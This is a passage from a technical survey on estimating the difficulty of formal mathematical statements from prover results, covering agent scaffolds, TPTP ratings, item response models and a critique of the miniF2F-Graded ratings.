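| Effective token complexity | 195 billion | 185 billion |

Restarting seems to take more than five times as many attempts as repairing, but slightly fewer tokens. The two provers are different models, so these figures can't show whether restarting is better than repairing. *Pythagoras-Prover* suggests that repair can get stuck when the first proof contains an early logical error, because later rounds tend to inherit it.

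A prover also uses compute when it reasons before answering, and a count of attempts doesn't include this. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 proved 15.69% of the statements without reasoning and 19.39% with its low reasoning setting, with the same limit of two repairs. They left out the medium and high settings because those were too slow and expensive.

### Agents with tools

An agent adds planning and tools to the repair loop. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold, the software that organises a model's calls and tools, built around general-purpose models with no specialised prover. LEAP first tries to prove the goal directly. The model writes an informal argument, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to errors. If this fails, the model proposes lemmas and a proof of the goal that uses them. Lean checks this sketch, with `sorry` allowed only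 in the lemmas, and another call to the model judges whether the lemmas make the problem easier. LEAP then treats each lemma as a new goal. It keeps all goals in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to the others.

The main test used 60 olympiad-style problems, which Lean experts formalized by hand, in a basic and an advanced set of 30 each. Kung and colleagues ran the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in several ways:

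| Gemini 3.1 Pro with | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 128 independent attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, another scaffold | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

On the advanced set, the same model solves 1 problem with single attempts and 17 with the LEAP scaffold, so a rating that names only the model is close to meaningless here. Part of the gain may come from a larger token budget, since LEAP's limit of two runs per problem need not use the same number of tokens as 128 single attempts.

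A smaller experiment makes it less likely that spending explains everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 of the 30 basic problems with one attempt and up to 20 revisions, and 6 with 128 independent attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 2 with revisions and 3 with independent attempts. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that feedback helped this prover. So whether a repair loop belongs above repeated sampling on the ladder seems to depend on the model.

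The scaffold also changes which problems look harder than others. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in both sets, but only 1 of 6 basic geometry problems and 1 of 8 advanced ones. Kung and colleagues attribute the low geometry scores to the difficulty of doing olympiad geometry in Lean without dedicated tools.

For strong agents, running times can distinguish problems by difficulty when success counts no longer can. LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent and a system from the company Axiom each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, so by success alone the twelve are equally easy. LEAP's running times ranged from 13 minutes on problem A1 to 122 minutes on A5. A5 was also the slowest problem for the other two systems, taking Numina-Lean-Agent 2,040 minutes and Axiom's system 518.

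Otherwise the three lists agree only loosely. Their rank correlations, calculated from the published minutes, are about 0.6 for LEAP and Axiom's system and about 0.3 for the other two pairs. B3 was the fastest problem for Axiom's system but the fifth slowest for LEAP. Some disagreement is expected even if the same problems are hard for all three systems, because the length of a single search varies so much. The ranking also depends on whether searches are measured in minutes or tokens. LEAP spent 90 minutes and about 236,000 tokens on A6, but 61 minutes and about a million tokens on A4.

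Lists of solved problems are much less informative than timings with a known limit. LEAP proved all nine of the Erdős problems (open questions posed by Paul Erdős) that AlphaProof Nexus, another agent, had proved. Kung and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the other problems AlphaProof Nexus considered. Because every censored result is missing, we can't tell from the nine successes how much search a typical problem in the collection would take.

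### Costs estimated from a found proof

Once a proof exists, its likelihood gives an indirect estimate of how much search is needed to find it. Minimo, the agent built by Poesia and colleagues, works in Peano, a proof environment that offers a finite list of actions at each step. A language model assigns each action a probability, and a tree search uses these probabilities to decide what to explore. The likelihood of a finished proof is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and it tracks the number of search iterations.

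A simpler search, in which the model samples each action from its own probabilities, shows why one would expect this. If a proof has five steps, each with probability 1/4, the model produces that proof once in 1,024 tries on average. Other proofs of the same statement can only raise the chance of success, so the likelihood of one proof is a lower bound on the pass rate of this random search, and its reciprocal is an upper bound on the mean number of attempts needed. The calculation is harder for Lean provers that reason at length before writing a proof, because many chains of reasoning can end in the same proof.

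For an unsolved statement, the model can score only the paths it has tried, so the likelihood of a successful path it hasn't found remains unknown. Proof length can predict success well, but it is also unknown before a proof is found. In *ProofGap*, five general-purpose models each solved at least 97% of the sampled steps whose reference proofs had one or two lines, but between 11% and 66% of those whose reference proofs had 16 or more.

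When a search fails, Minimo looks for other statements that the search proved along the way and trains on those. Each of these statements has a proof, so it has a likelihood and can be given a difficulty rating, but the original conjecture still has no rating.

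## Combining provers by the fraction that fail

Pass rates and search effort each describe a single prover. When several provers attempt the same statements, the simplest way to combine their results is to rate each statement by the fraction of provers that fail on it. The oldest working system of this kind belongs to TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a library of test problems for classical automated provers, which search for proofs using fixed rules of inference, mostly without language models. TPTP has published difficulty ratings since 1997, and its release 9.2.0 lists 26,264 problems.

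### The TPTP procedure

The paper behind the method, *Evaluating General Purpose ATP Systems*, aimed to determine which provers work well on which types of problem. This required sorting the problems into classes and rating their difficulty.

The classes are necessary because classical provers specialise. Waldmeister, for instance, accepts only problems built from single equations (Sutcliffe 2016, *Things You Can’t do With a Vampire*). *Progress in Automated Theorem Proving, 1997–2001* (Sutcliffe, Fuchs and Suttner 2001) used 16 classes, defined by features such as whether a problem contains equality and whether its conjecture is a theorem. Each class has its own set of provers, so a rating of 0.5 can mean different things in different classes.

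Lean provers accept any statement, so a similar split isn't necessary, although tests by Liu and colleagues showed that the provers' strengths differ by field. New Lean statements can't be separated into theorems and non-theorems, because nobody knows yet which are which.

Within a class, one prover subsumes another if it solves every problem the other solves and at least one more. The procedure drops all subsumed provers. The remaining provers are the contributors, and a problem's rating is the fraction of contributors that fail on it. Problems rated 0.00 are easy, those rated 1.00 are unsolved, and those in between are difficult.

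Suppose prover A solves problems 1 to 4, B solves 1 and 2, C solves 1 and 5, and nobody solves 6. A subsumes B, so B drops out. C solves no more problems than B but stays in, because A fails on problem 5. A later prover, D, solves only problem 6.

| Problem | Contributors that solve it | Rating from A and C | Rating from A, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3, 4 | A | 0.50 | 0.67 |
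| 5 | C | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | D | 1.00 | 0.67 |

D solves only one problem but raises the ratings of the other five, and problem 6 now has the same rating as problems 2 to 5. Problem 1 no longer counts as easy, although A and C still solve it. TPTP ratings can therefore rise as well as fall over the years, and TPTP prints a release number beside each one.

Dropping B also discards information. B solves problem 2 but not 3 or 4, which suggests that problem 2 is the easiest of the three. Without B, all three get the same rating. When a class has too few contributors, Sutcliffe and colleagues readmit strong provers that the rule dropped. If B counts alongside A and C, problem 2 gets 0.33 and problems 3 to 5 get 0.67.

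TPTP uses only contributors in order to avoid weak systems, according to its *Problem and System Ratings*. But a weak prover can remain a contributor by solving one unusual problem. Sutcliffe gives results for a class of 274 problems in which the task is to show that a set of formulas is consistent. Vampire solved 273 of them. Mace4 solved 213, including the one Vampire missed, so both are contributors. The 61 problems that Vampire solved and Mace4 didn't are therefore rated 0.50. If Mace4 had also missed the one Vampire missed, Vampire would have subsumed Mace4 and been the only contributor, and all 61 would have been rated 0.00.

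The largest class in the same study has 4,974 problems and 24 contributors. Vampire solved 94% of the problems that at least one contributor could solve, but the average rating of those problems works out to 0.50. Only 47 problems were solved by all 24 contributors, and the weakest, Alt-Ergo, solved 548. Alt-Ergo's failures count as much as Vampire's, whereas an item response model would account for the difference in ability.

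These distortions matter little when the ratings are used only to exclude the easiest and hardest problems. The field's annual competition, for example, draws on problems with ratings from 0.21 to 0.99, according to TPTP's *Systems, Problems, and Ranking*.

### Why the time limit hardly matters for classical provers

The procedure records only whether each prover solved a problem, which could depend on how long the prover was allowed to run. Sutcliffe and colleagues argue that in practice this makes little difference. Their data came from developers who had tested their own provers under various time and memory limits. For each prover, they plotted the solution times in increasing order. The curves stay low at first and then climb steeply. Beyond the start of the climb, which they call the Peter Principle Point, a moderate increase in time brings few new solutions. Sutcliffe considers 300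 seconds an adequate limit for the provers in the later study.

Sutcliffe and colleagues fit these curves with an exponential:

```
t = a × e^(b × x)
```

Here t is the time taken for the x-th solution, and a and b are constants. Solving for x gives x = ln(t/a)/b, so each doubling of the time adds ln 2/b problems. In one class of 111 problems, the best provers of 1997 together solved 69, and the slowest solution took 875 seconds. The fitted curve implies that solving 97 would have taken about 1.6 million seconds, or nearly 19 days, which works out to two or three extra problems per doubling. However, 19 days is a long extrapolation from 15 minutes of data.

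The argument applies to moderate changes in the limit, since a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings and would still matter. It also helps that a classical prover usually gives much the same result when rerun with the same settings.

### When the solved set depends on luck

For provers that sample proofs from a language model, the argument only partly holds. Pythagoras-Prover's last doubling on PutnamBench, from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts, added only 5 solutions, so the attempt limit barely affects the total at that level. But many evaluations stop at 32 attempts or fewer, and doubling from 32 to 64 raised Pythagoras-Prover's total by almost a quarter, from 48 to 59.

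A flattening curve doesn't show that a model has reached the limit of its ability either. *ProofCompass* (2025) describes a method in which a general-purpose model writes proof plans for a specialised prover and extracts useful lemmas from the prover's failed attempts. On the miniF2F benchmark, the prover did about as well with 128 guided attempts as it did on average with 3,200 unguided ones.

The gain from doubling the attempts also measures how much luck affects which problems a prover solves. Two independent runs of k attempts amount to one run of 2k, so the number of problems that the second run solves and the first misses is, on average, the gain from doubling k. If Pythagoras-Prover's totals are typical, two runs with 32 attempts per problem would each solve about 11 problems that the other missed, so they would disagree on about 22 of the 59 problems that at least one of them solves.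 With 1,024 attempts per problem, they would disagree on about 10 of 93.

That disagreement is small for a total, but it matters for subsumption, which can depend on a single problem. If a second run solves on average five problems that the first misses, the chance that it solves no such problems is below 1%. Two runs of the same prover would therefore almost always count as two contributors, each appearing able to solve problems that the other can't.

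Subsumption also doesn't reliably remove a prover that is worse on every statement. Suppose a strong prover has a pass rate of 2% on each of 20 statements, a weak one has 1%, and both make 32 attempts per statement. On any one statement, the chance that the weak prover succeeds and the strong one fails is about 14%. Subsumption requires that this happen on none of the 20, and the chance of that is only about 4%. A larger budget would make the results on these 20 statements reliable, but results would still depend on luck for harder statements with pass rates near 1/n, where n is the new number of attempts.

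One remedy is to replace each prover's yes or no with 1 − pass@k, its probability of failing all k attempts, and average these over the panel. The choice of k still affects which statements look harder. Suppose two provers each make 128 attempts at each of two statements, X and Y. On X, one prover succeeds 64 times and the other never succeeds, while on Y each succeeds twice.

| Rating of | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
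|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Statement Y | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

The last column matches the original yes-or-no rule, under which Y is easy because both provers solved it at least once. With a single attempt, Y is much harder than the other statement. A published rating of this kind therefore needs to include its k.

### Provers with common ancestors

Different provers can also behave almost like repeated runs of one prover. Lean provers often share a base model or training data, and those that do will probably fail on many of the same statements. Of the 13 systems that *MathAdv* compares, five are versions of DeepSeek-Prover and four are versions of Goedel-Prover. If all 13 formed a panel, these two families would account for nine of the 13 results on every statement.

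Suppose the panel has only contributors A and C from the earlier example, without D, and we add A2, a retrained version of A that can no longer solve problem 4 but can now solve problem 6. Neither version subsumes the other, so both count. The ratings of problems 2 and 3 fall from 0.50 to 0.33, and the rating of problem 5 rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Problem 5 is now rated twice as hard as problem 2, only because the panel contains A's approach twice.

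Some classical provers are also related to each other. Sutcliffe lists 14 contributors for a class of 284 problems about equations, and the three with the highest scores are all versions of the prover E.

We can roughly estimate how much information such a panel loses by treating it as a sample from all the provers that could have been used. By a standard formula from survey sampling, m provers with an average correlation of r between their results on a statement are worth m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 13 provers and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. The 0.5 is an assumption, and estimating the real correlation would require each prover's result on each statement, which a table of total scores doesn't provide.

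Merging relatives before counting avoids the double votes. *Lean-auto* (2025), a study of an interface between Lean and classical provers, does this when it counts the theorems that only one tool can solve. Before comparing tools, it combines the variants of each into a "virtual best solver", which solves a theorem if any variant does. In the example above, merging A and A2 returns problem 5 to 0.50. But a family with many variants then gets many more tries at each statement than a prover without relatives. Someone also has to decide what counts as a family, which is difficult when developers don't disclose their training data.

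### What a panel adds to its best member

If provers have different strengths, the panel together should solve many more problems than its best member. Sutcliffe publishes the counts needed to check this for classical provers:

| Class | Problems | Solved by the best prover | Solved by at least one contributor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems with some equality | 4,974 | 3,934 | 4,171 | 6% |
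| First-order theorems with equality only | 284 | 238 | 257 | 8% |
| Higher-order theorems with equality | 1,921 | 1,537 | 1,707 | 11% |
| Consistent sets of formulas with equality | 493 | 355 | 402 | 13% |

These gains are modest, given that the first class has 23 contributors besides the best one. But Vampire alone would probably have gained less from the same computing time, because classical provers solve so few extra problems once their curves turn upwards.

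When provers are sampled, extra attempts alone can raise the number of problems solved. If two provers make 32 attempts each, their combined total should therefore be compared with the total from 64 attempts by the better one. On PutnamBench, a second prover would have to solve more than 11 of the problems that Pythagoras-Prover missed in its first 32 attempts to add more than Pythagoras-Prover could by continuing.

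Total scores are a poor measure of how well two Lean provers complement each other. The two best systems in *MathAdv* are Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved 21.88% of the problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with an added search procedure, which solved 16.56%. Together they could have solved between 21.88%, if the weaker system solved no additional problems, and 38.44%, if they solved none of the same problems.

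On the textbook steps in *ProofGap*, the eight standard tactics add only about 60 steps to the roughly 9,200 that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved, an increase of less than 1%. If the eight tactics count as one prover, those 60 steps mean that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B does not subsume it. In a panel of these two provers, about 6,400 steps that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved would get a rating of 0.50 only because no tactic could close them.

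## Item response models for provers and statements

A failure fraction counts every prover equally, and it can't be used to compare statements that different provers attempted. Suppose a weak prover proves one statement in 8 of 64 attempts, and a much stronger prover has the same pass rate on another. The second statement is presumably harder. Item response models, which come from research on exams, account for this by estimating each prover's ability and each statement's difficulty on a common scale. In these models' terminology, the statements are items and the provers are respondents.

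### One difficulty per statement

In the one-parameter model, the pass rate P depends only on the gap between the prover's ability θ and the statement's difficulty b:

```
P = σ(θ − b),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

A prover whose ability equals a statement's difficulty succeeds on half its attempts. A prover one unit above the difficulty succeeds on 73%, and a prover two units above succeeds on 88%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by about 2.7.

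Exams usually give one right or wrong answer per person and question, but a prover can attempt the same statement many times. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, handle repeated attempts with a binomial likelihood. They rated the questions of 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other fields, though none in Lean. If a prover makes n attempts at a statement and c of them succeed, that pair contributes the factor

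```
C(n, c) × P^c × (1 − P)^(n − c)
```

and the likelihood is the product of these factors over all pairs. When the abilities are already known, the best-fitting b is the value at which the expected total of successes equals the observed total.

Here is an example with three provers of known ability, each making 64 attempts at two statements:

| Prover's ability | Successes on A | Expected if b = 3.0 | Successes on B | Expected if b = 3.5 |
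|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.6 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 32 | 32.0 | 2 | 24.2 |

A difficulty of 3 fits statement A almost perfectly. The best value for statement B is about 3.5, but even that fits very poorly, because the model always predicts more successes for stronger provers. A pattern like B's might arise if the proof was in the weakest prover's training data, or if only that prover could produce the right tactic.

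The fit still assigns B a difficulty, and rates it harder than A only because B has fewer total successes (30 against 41). If every prover makes the same number of attempts at every statement, the one-parameter model ranks the statements exactly as their average pass rates do. Sun and colleagues prefer the model to average failure rates because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, but in a complete table the capability of the failing models doesn't affect the order.

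The model does help when the table is incomplete. If the two provers in the opening example have abilities of −1 and 3, the two statements with 8 successes in 64 attempts get difficulties of 0.95 and 4.95. The model also changes the spacing between ratings. A drop in one prover's pass rate from 2% to 1% raises the difficulty b by 0.70, while a drop from 51% to 50% raises it by 0.04. For a statement with no successes, the likelihood keeps increasing as b grows, so the estimate is infinite unless a prior keeps it finite.

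### Adding a steepness

The two-parameter model gives each statement a second number, the discrimination a:

```
P = σ(a × (θ − b))
```

The difficulty b is still the ability at which half the attempts succeed, and a determines how quickly the pass rate rises with ability around that point. A prover whose ability is one unit above b succeeds 62% of the time if a is 0.5 and 88% of the time if a is 2.

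*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) applies this item response model to ProofGrid, a benchmark of machine-checked proofs. The proofs are written in small logical languages designed to fit in a prompt, so an LLM needs no Lean syntax or Mathlib. Unlike Lean, the checker tolerates minor slips in notation. In one proof-writing task, one problem has a fitted difficulty of about −0.68 and another has 1.19. A third has a discrimination of about 2.45, so small differences in ability change its pass rate a lot. The fits indicated that most of the tasks separate middling LLMs well, but none is particularly good at separating much weaker ones.

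When two statements have different discriminations, their order of difficulty can depend on the prover's ability. Let statement X have a = 2 and b = 1, and statement Y have a = 0.5 and b = 0. A prover of ability 3 proves X on 98% of attempts and Y on 82%. A prover of ability −1 proves X on 2% and Y on 38%. X is easier than Y for the strong prover, despite its higher b, and harder for the weak one. In the one-parameter model the curves never cross, so the order is the same for every prover. Anyone who publishes only b from a two-parameter fit should say that it ranks statements by the ability needed for a 50% pass rate, which may be the wrong comparison for a prover far from that level.

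A negative discrimination could describe statement B from the table reasonably well (a would be about −0.6). Most software doesn't allow negative values, because an exam question that better students get wrong is normally a mistake. The estimate then ends up at or near zero, and the difficulty becomes meaningless, because a nearly flat curve crosses 50% at an extreme ability or not at all. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, had this problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used data from about 6,500 models, most of them represented by the probability they gave to the correct option. Discrimination was zero for 121 of the 270 questions in high school mathematics, compared with only 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. Mathematics also had the lowest average discrimination of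 any subject. This suggests that fitting two parameters to theorems may work poorly, although multiple-choice answers given without working are very different from Lean proofs.

### What the models assume

Both models place all provers on a single line. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that this is never quite true, and that in practice it's enough for one ability to dominate. They fit each ProofGrid task separately, since checking a proof may draw on other abilities than writing one. A collection of Lean statements could need the same treatment by field. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the harder group of fields for Goedel-Prover-V2 was the easier one for GPT-5.1, which suggests at least two kinds of ability. (It isn't conclusive, because averages over two fields can also swap places if difficulties are more spread out in one of them.)

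The models also assume that, given a prover's ability and the statements' difficulties, its success on one statement is independent of its success on the others. Machine-written collections can easily violate this. A prover that finds the key lemma for one of LeanConjecturer's variations on a theorem will probably prove several others, and the fit would count these successes as separate evidence of ability when they are nearly the same evidence. Similarly, results from related provers would be counted as separate evidence of a statement's difficulty, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that their standard errors for items rely on independent respondents.

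The data can't determine where zero is on the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps θ − b unchanged. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary as well, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving every a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. One convention fixes the scale by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sun and colleagues instead use Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both abilities and difficulties. Under either convention, a difficulty of 3 means little without a description of the panel, and ratings from different years need aligning before comparison.

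### miniF2F-Graded

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models*, applied these ideas to Lean. (The earlier work by Zhang, Cai and Chen is by a different team.) They rated all 488 theorems of miniF2F and published the result as miniF2F-Graded. Four models served as annotators, each with 128 attempts per theorem and up to 2,048 tokens per proof:

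| Annotating model | Theorems proved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX4, a programming model | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Llemma, a mathematics model | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| TheoremLlama, trained on Lean proofs | 41.6% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, trained on Lean proofs | 58.6% | 47.7% |

They first tried a standard item response fit, but the estimates were too close together, which they attributed to having only four respondents. The model in their appendix describes a single right or wrong outcome for each prover and theorem. If they recorded only whether each prover had ever proved the theorem, there were just 16 possible patterns for 488 theorems, which may also have contributed. A binomial likelihood would have used all 128 attempts and distinguished many more theorems, though still with four respondents.

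They replaced the fit with a direct formula. It starts from P, the average of the four pass rates on a theorem, and applies a correction based on which models proved it. The paper prints the formula as

```
P' = P − 0.005 × (sum of 1/θ over the models that proved the theorem)
difficulty = −P' / (1 − P')
```

Here θ is the share of all 488 theorems that a model proved at least once. Zhang and colleagues then rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. For each of the six pairs of annotators, they divided the difference in pass rates on the theorem by the difference in θ, then averaged the results to get the theorem's discrimination.

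The 127 theorems that no annotator proved form Level 4. The other 361 fall into three groups of nearly equal size. To test the levels, Zhang and colleagues gave six other models 128 attempts at each theorem. The table shows the share proved at least once:

| Level | Theorems | Average of the six models | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 71.0% | 59.2% | 100% |
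| 2 | 120 | 39.2% | 10.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 121 | 10.2% | 2.5% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 127 | 0.3% | 0% | 1.6% |

The last column isn't an independent test, because the developers made the strongest annotator by training DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT further with reinforcement learning. One would expect the two models to prove much the same theorems. MetaMath-Llemma, another of the six, is a retrained version of the annotator Llemma. Qwen2.5-Coder, a general programming model, has no such connection to the annotators, and its results also fall steeply from level to level. The levels therefore reflect difficulty for at least one unrelated model, although it proved so few theorems in Levels 3 and 4 that its results are weak evidence about the harder half.

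Human ratings did much worse. People had already assigned levels from 1 to 5 to 260 of the theorems, which come from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. On average, the six models proved 46.0%, 47.3%, 46.0%, 43.3% and 42.1% of the theorems at these levels, so the pass rate barely changed with the level. The easiest level is small (the published rates imply 21 theorems), but the other four have at least 50 each. One likely reason is that translation into Lean changes the task. A problem that asks a student to expand 7(3y + 2) becomes a theorem that the expression equals 21y + 14, so the prover is given the answer and only has to verify it.

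The ratings may also reflect what the annotators saw in training. The average difficulty is 0.69 for miniF2F's validation set and 0.81 for its test set. Zhang and colleagues consider this gap unsurprising because developers may have trained their models on the validation set.

### Problems with the direct formula

The minus sign in the correction looks like a misprint. If only DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proves a theorem, in 1 of its 128 attempts, the average pass rate P is about 0.002 and the correction is about 0.0085. Subtracting the correction makes P' negative and the difficulty slightly positive. A theorem that no model proves has a difficulty of exactly zero, so it would be rated easier. But in the published ratings, every unproved theorem has the maximum of 1, and no proved theorem exceeds 0.9864. A plus sign gives this order and agrees closely with the individual ratings that Zhang and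 colleagues list. It also fits their explanation that a theorem should count as easier when more models, and weaker ones, have proved it.

Even with the sign fixed, the correction makes some ratings depend heavily on luck. A single success by CodeGeeX4 adds 0.005/0.08, or about 0.063, to P'. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL would need 32 more successes to add as much. CodeGeeX4 proved 39 theorems, with only about two accepted proofs each, so on a second run it would probably miss several of them and their difficulty ratings would jump.

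The second line of the formula has a different problem. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stretch the scale near 0 and 1, and they give the example that pass rates of 0.01 and 0.1 may differ more in difficulty than 0.6 and 0.7. Item response models achieve this with the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The printed formula leaves out the logarithm and uses the odds themselves:

| Pass rates compared | Difference in odds | Difference in log-odds |
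|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

Odds spread out the easy theorems, whose pass rates are near 1, and leave the hard ones squeezed together. Using odds instead of log-odds doesn't change the levels, because they depend only on the order of the theorems, which is the same on both scales. It affects any calculation that uses the distances between difficulties, including the adaptive test that Zhang and colleagues built on these ratings.

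Although the rating uses four models, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL produced about 92% of all the accepted proofs, so it largely determines the average pass rate P. Several theorems have a printed rating of 0.5561, which is about what the formula (with the plus sign) gives when DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL succeeds on all 128 attempts and the other three models never do. Those theorems land near the middle of the scale because of which four models were chosen. If the three weak models were replaced with provers about as strong as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the same theorems would probably be among the easiest.

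### Adaptive testing

Once the statements have ratings, we can measure a new prover without running it on all of them. An attempt is most informative when its outcome is hard to predict. In the one-parameter model, an attempt with pass probability P provides P(1 − P) of information about the prover's ability, which is highest when P is one half. The two-parameter model multiplies this by a², where a is the statement's discrimination. An adaptive test repeatedly picks the statements that are most informative at the current estimate of ability, runs the prover on them and updates the estimate.

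The test by Zhang and colleagues starts every prover at an ability score of 0.5 and selects five theorems per round. After each theorem, the score changes by 0.004 × a × (r − P), where r is the prover's observed pass rate over 128 attempts and P is the model's prediction. The test ends when the score has changed by less than 0.01 per round for ten rounds in a row. Over the ten models they tested, including the four annotators, it made 116.5 theorem selections on average, equal to about 24% of the full set of 488. It ranked the models in the same order as the number of theorems they proved, except for one pair whose totals differed by one theorem. The test would save considerable computing time, since running one model with seven billion parameters on the full set took 39.3 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

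The published record for one of the models, DeepSeek-Prover-V1, gives reason for doubt. The test made 55 selections but covered only 16 different theorems. Each repeated theorem has exactly the same pass rate every time, so the test apparently reused old results. The score rose in all eleven rounds, from 0.500 to 0.532. The increases were small enough to meet the stopping rule, but there is no sign that the score had settled.

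The step size also limits how high a score can get. Even a prover that succeeded on every attempt would gain only about 0.1 in 55 selections. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT finished at 0.5995 after 55 selections, close to that limit, and its successor, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, finished at 0.6234 after 65. The ten extra selections could account for nearly 0.02 of the 0.024 gap. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present the gap as evidence that their method reveals a difference barely visible in the number of theorems proved. The successor's higher pass rate per attempt (47.7% against 44.9%) is simpler and better evidence that it is stronger.

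Another weakness is that, for any ability between 0 and 1, the formula can only predict pass rates between 27% and 73%, because the rescaled difficulties lie between 0 and 1 and the rescaled discriminations are at most 1. Most of miniF2F's theorems have pass rates outside that range for most of the models tested. The test also never selects unproved theorems, because their discrimination is zero and they therefore provide no information, so a prover that could prove all of Level 4 would get no credit for it.

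Adaptive testing can still work if it has a sound scale and a stopping rule based on the uncertainty of the estimate. The method also works in reverse to rate a new statement, with the provers' abilities fixed from earlier statements and only the new statement's b left to estimate. Sun and colleagues rate new questions this way, choosing the b that best fits each model's success rate. In the example with statement A, 64 attempts by the prover of ability 3 give about 14 times as much information about b as 64 attempts by the prover of ability −1. An evaluator could therefore start with a middling prover and switch to a stronger or weaker one depending on the result.

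Sun and colleagues used their ratings to fill gaps in benchmarks. They had a language model rewrite existing questions, rated each new version, and kept the one closest to the difficulty they wanted. The chosen questions missed their targets by an average of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure probably overstates the accuracy, because they picked the question with the closest estimate from up to 128 candidates per gap. Estimates from new attempts at the chosen questions would likely be further from the targets. Generating Lean statements until one appears to have the right difficulty carries the same risk.

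### How many provers are enough

Panels in recent work range from four models to thousands. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most of their benchmarks, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and chose them to cover a public ranking from top to bottom. Each model answered each question 32 times on four small competition sets and 4 or 8 times on the other sets. To test whether 12 models were enough, they removed one at a time and re-estimated the difficulties. The average correlation between the new and original difficulties was at least 0.97 for every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91.

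Each reduced panel shares 11 of its 12 models with the full one, so these correlations are less reassuring than they look. A better test compares two panels with no models in common. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 open models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, then split the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulties separately for each group. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992.

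A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts how such a correlation changes with the size of the panels. If two panels of N models correlate at r, then r/(1 − r) is proportional to N. Paquin and Jain use it to extrapolate up to the full 1,000 models. Extrapolating down gives these values:

| Models in each panel | Predicted correlation between two panels' difficulties |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 |
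| 12 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 0.90 |
| 76 | 0.95 |

This is only a rough guide for Lean. Each model answered each MMLU question once, and guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Provers can make many attempts and almost never prove a theorem by luck, and a panel picked to span the range of ability should beat a random one, so 12 provers may well do better than 0.75. But the 1,000 models contained many near-duplicates. Paquin and Jain count 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of model family and size. Both halves of the split drew on the same families, so the high correlation shows that the difficulties are stable across models of the same kinds, but not that they would hold for a new family.

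Extra attempts are easy to obtain, but they don't replace extra provers. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying one model repeatedly may reduce noise but doesn't add independent respondents. In their simulations, which assumed that the item response model was correct, the error in the item parameters shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of respondents, so halving the error takes four times as many provers.

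More attempts by the same provers eventually stop improving the estimate of a statement's difficulty, as a calculation with statement A shows. If the one-parameter model held exactly, the three provers' 192 attempts would determine b with a standard error of 0.2, and ten times as many attempts would reduce this to 0.065. But one real prover may happen to know a lemma that a particular proof needs, while another may not. Suppose such differences shift each prover's effective ability on a given statement by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of b is then about 0.76 with 64 attempts per prover and 0.73 with 640. The extra 1,728 attempts measure the shifts of these three provers more precisely but barely improve the estimate of how hard the statement would be for a fourth. A standard error computed from the binomial likelihood would still be 0.065 with 640 attempts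 per prover, because that likelihood has no term for the shifts.

It may not be possible to assemble a large panel of Lean provers, because few developers build them and many of the available ones are related. A small panel is a particular problem for a two-parameter fit. With ProofGrid's 24 models and one outcome per model on each problem, the fit has to estimate each problem's difficulty and discrimination from 24 yes-or-no results. For a Lean panel of about a dozen provers, the one-parameter model is the safer choice, with error bars based on the number of provers rather than the number of attempts.

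### Checking whether the model fits

A fit needs checking because it produces numbers even for patterns like statement B's. The most direct check is to compare observed and expected successes for each prover and statement, as in the table for A and B. Zhang and colleagues suggest investigating any theorem with negative discrimination, which may indicate contaminated training data or a weak model with an unusual strength. They found no such theorem, but their annotators were so unequal in strength that reversals were unlikely.

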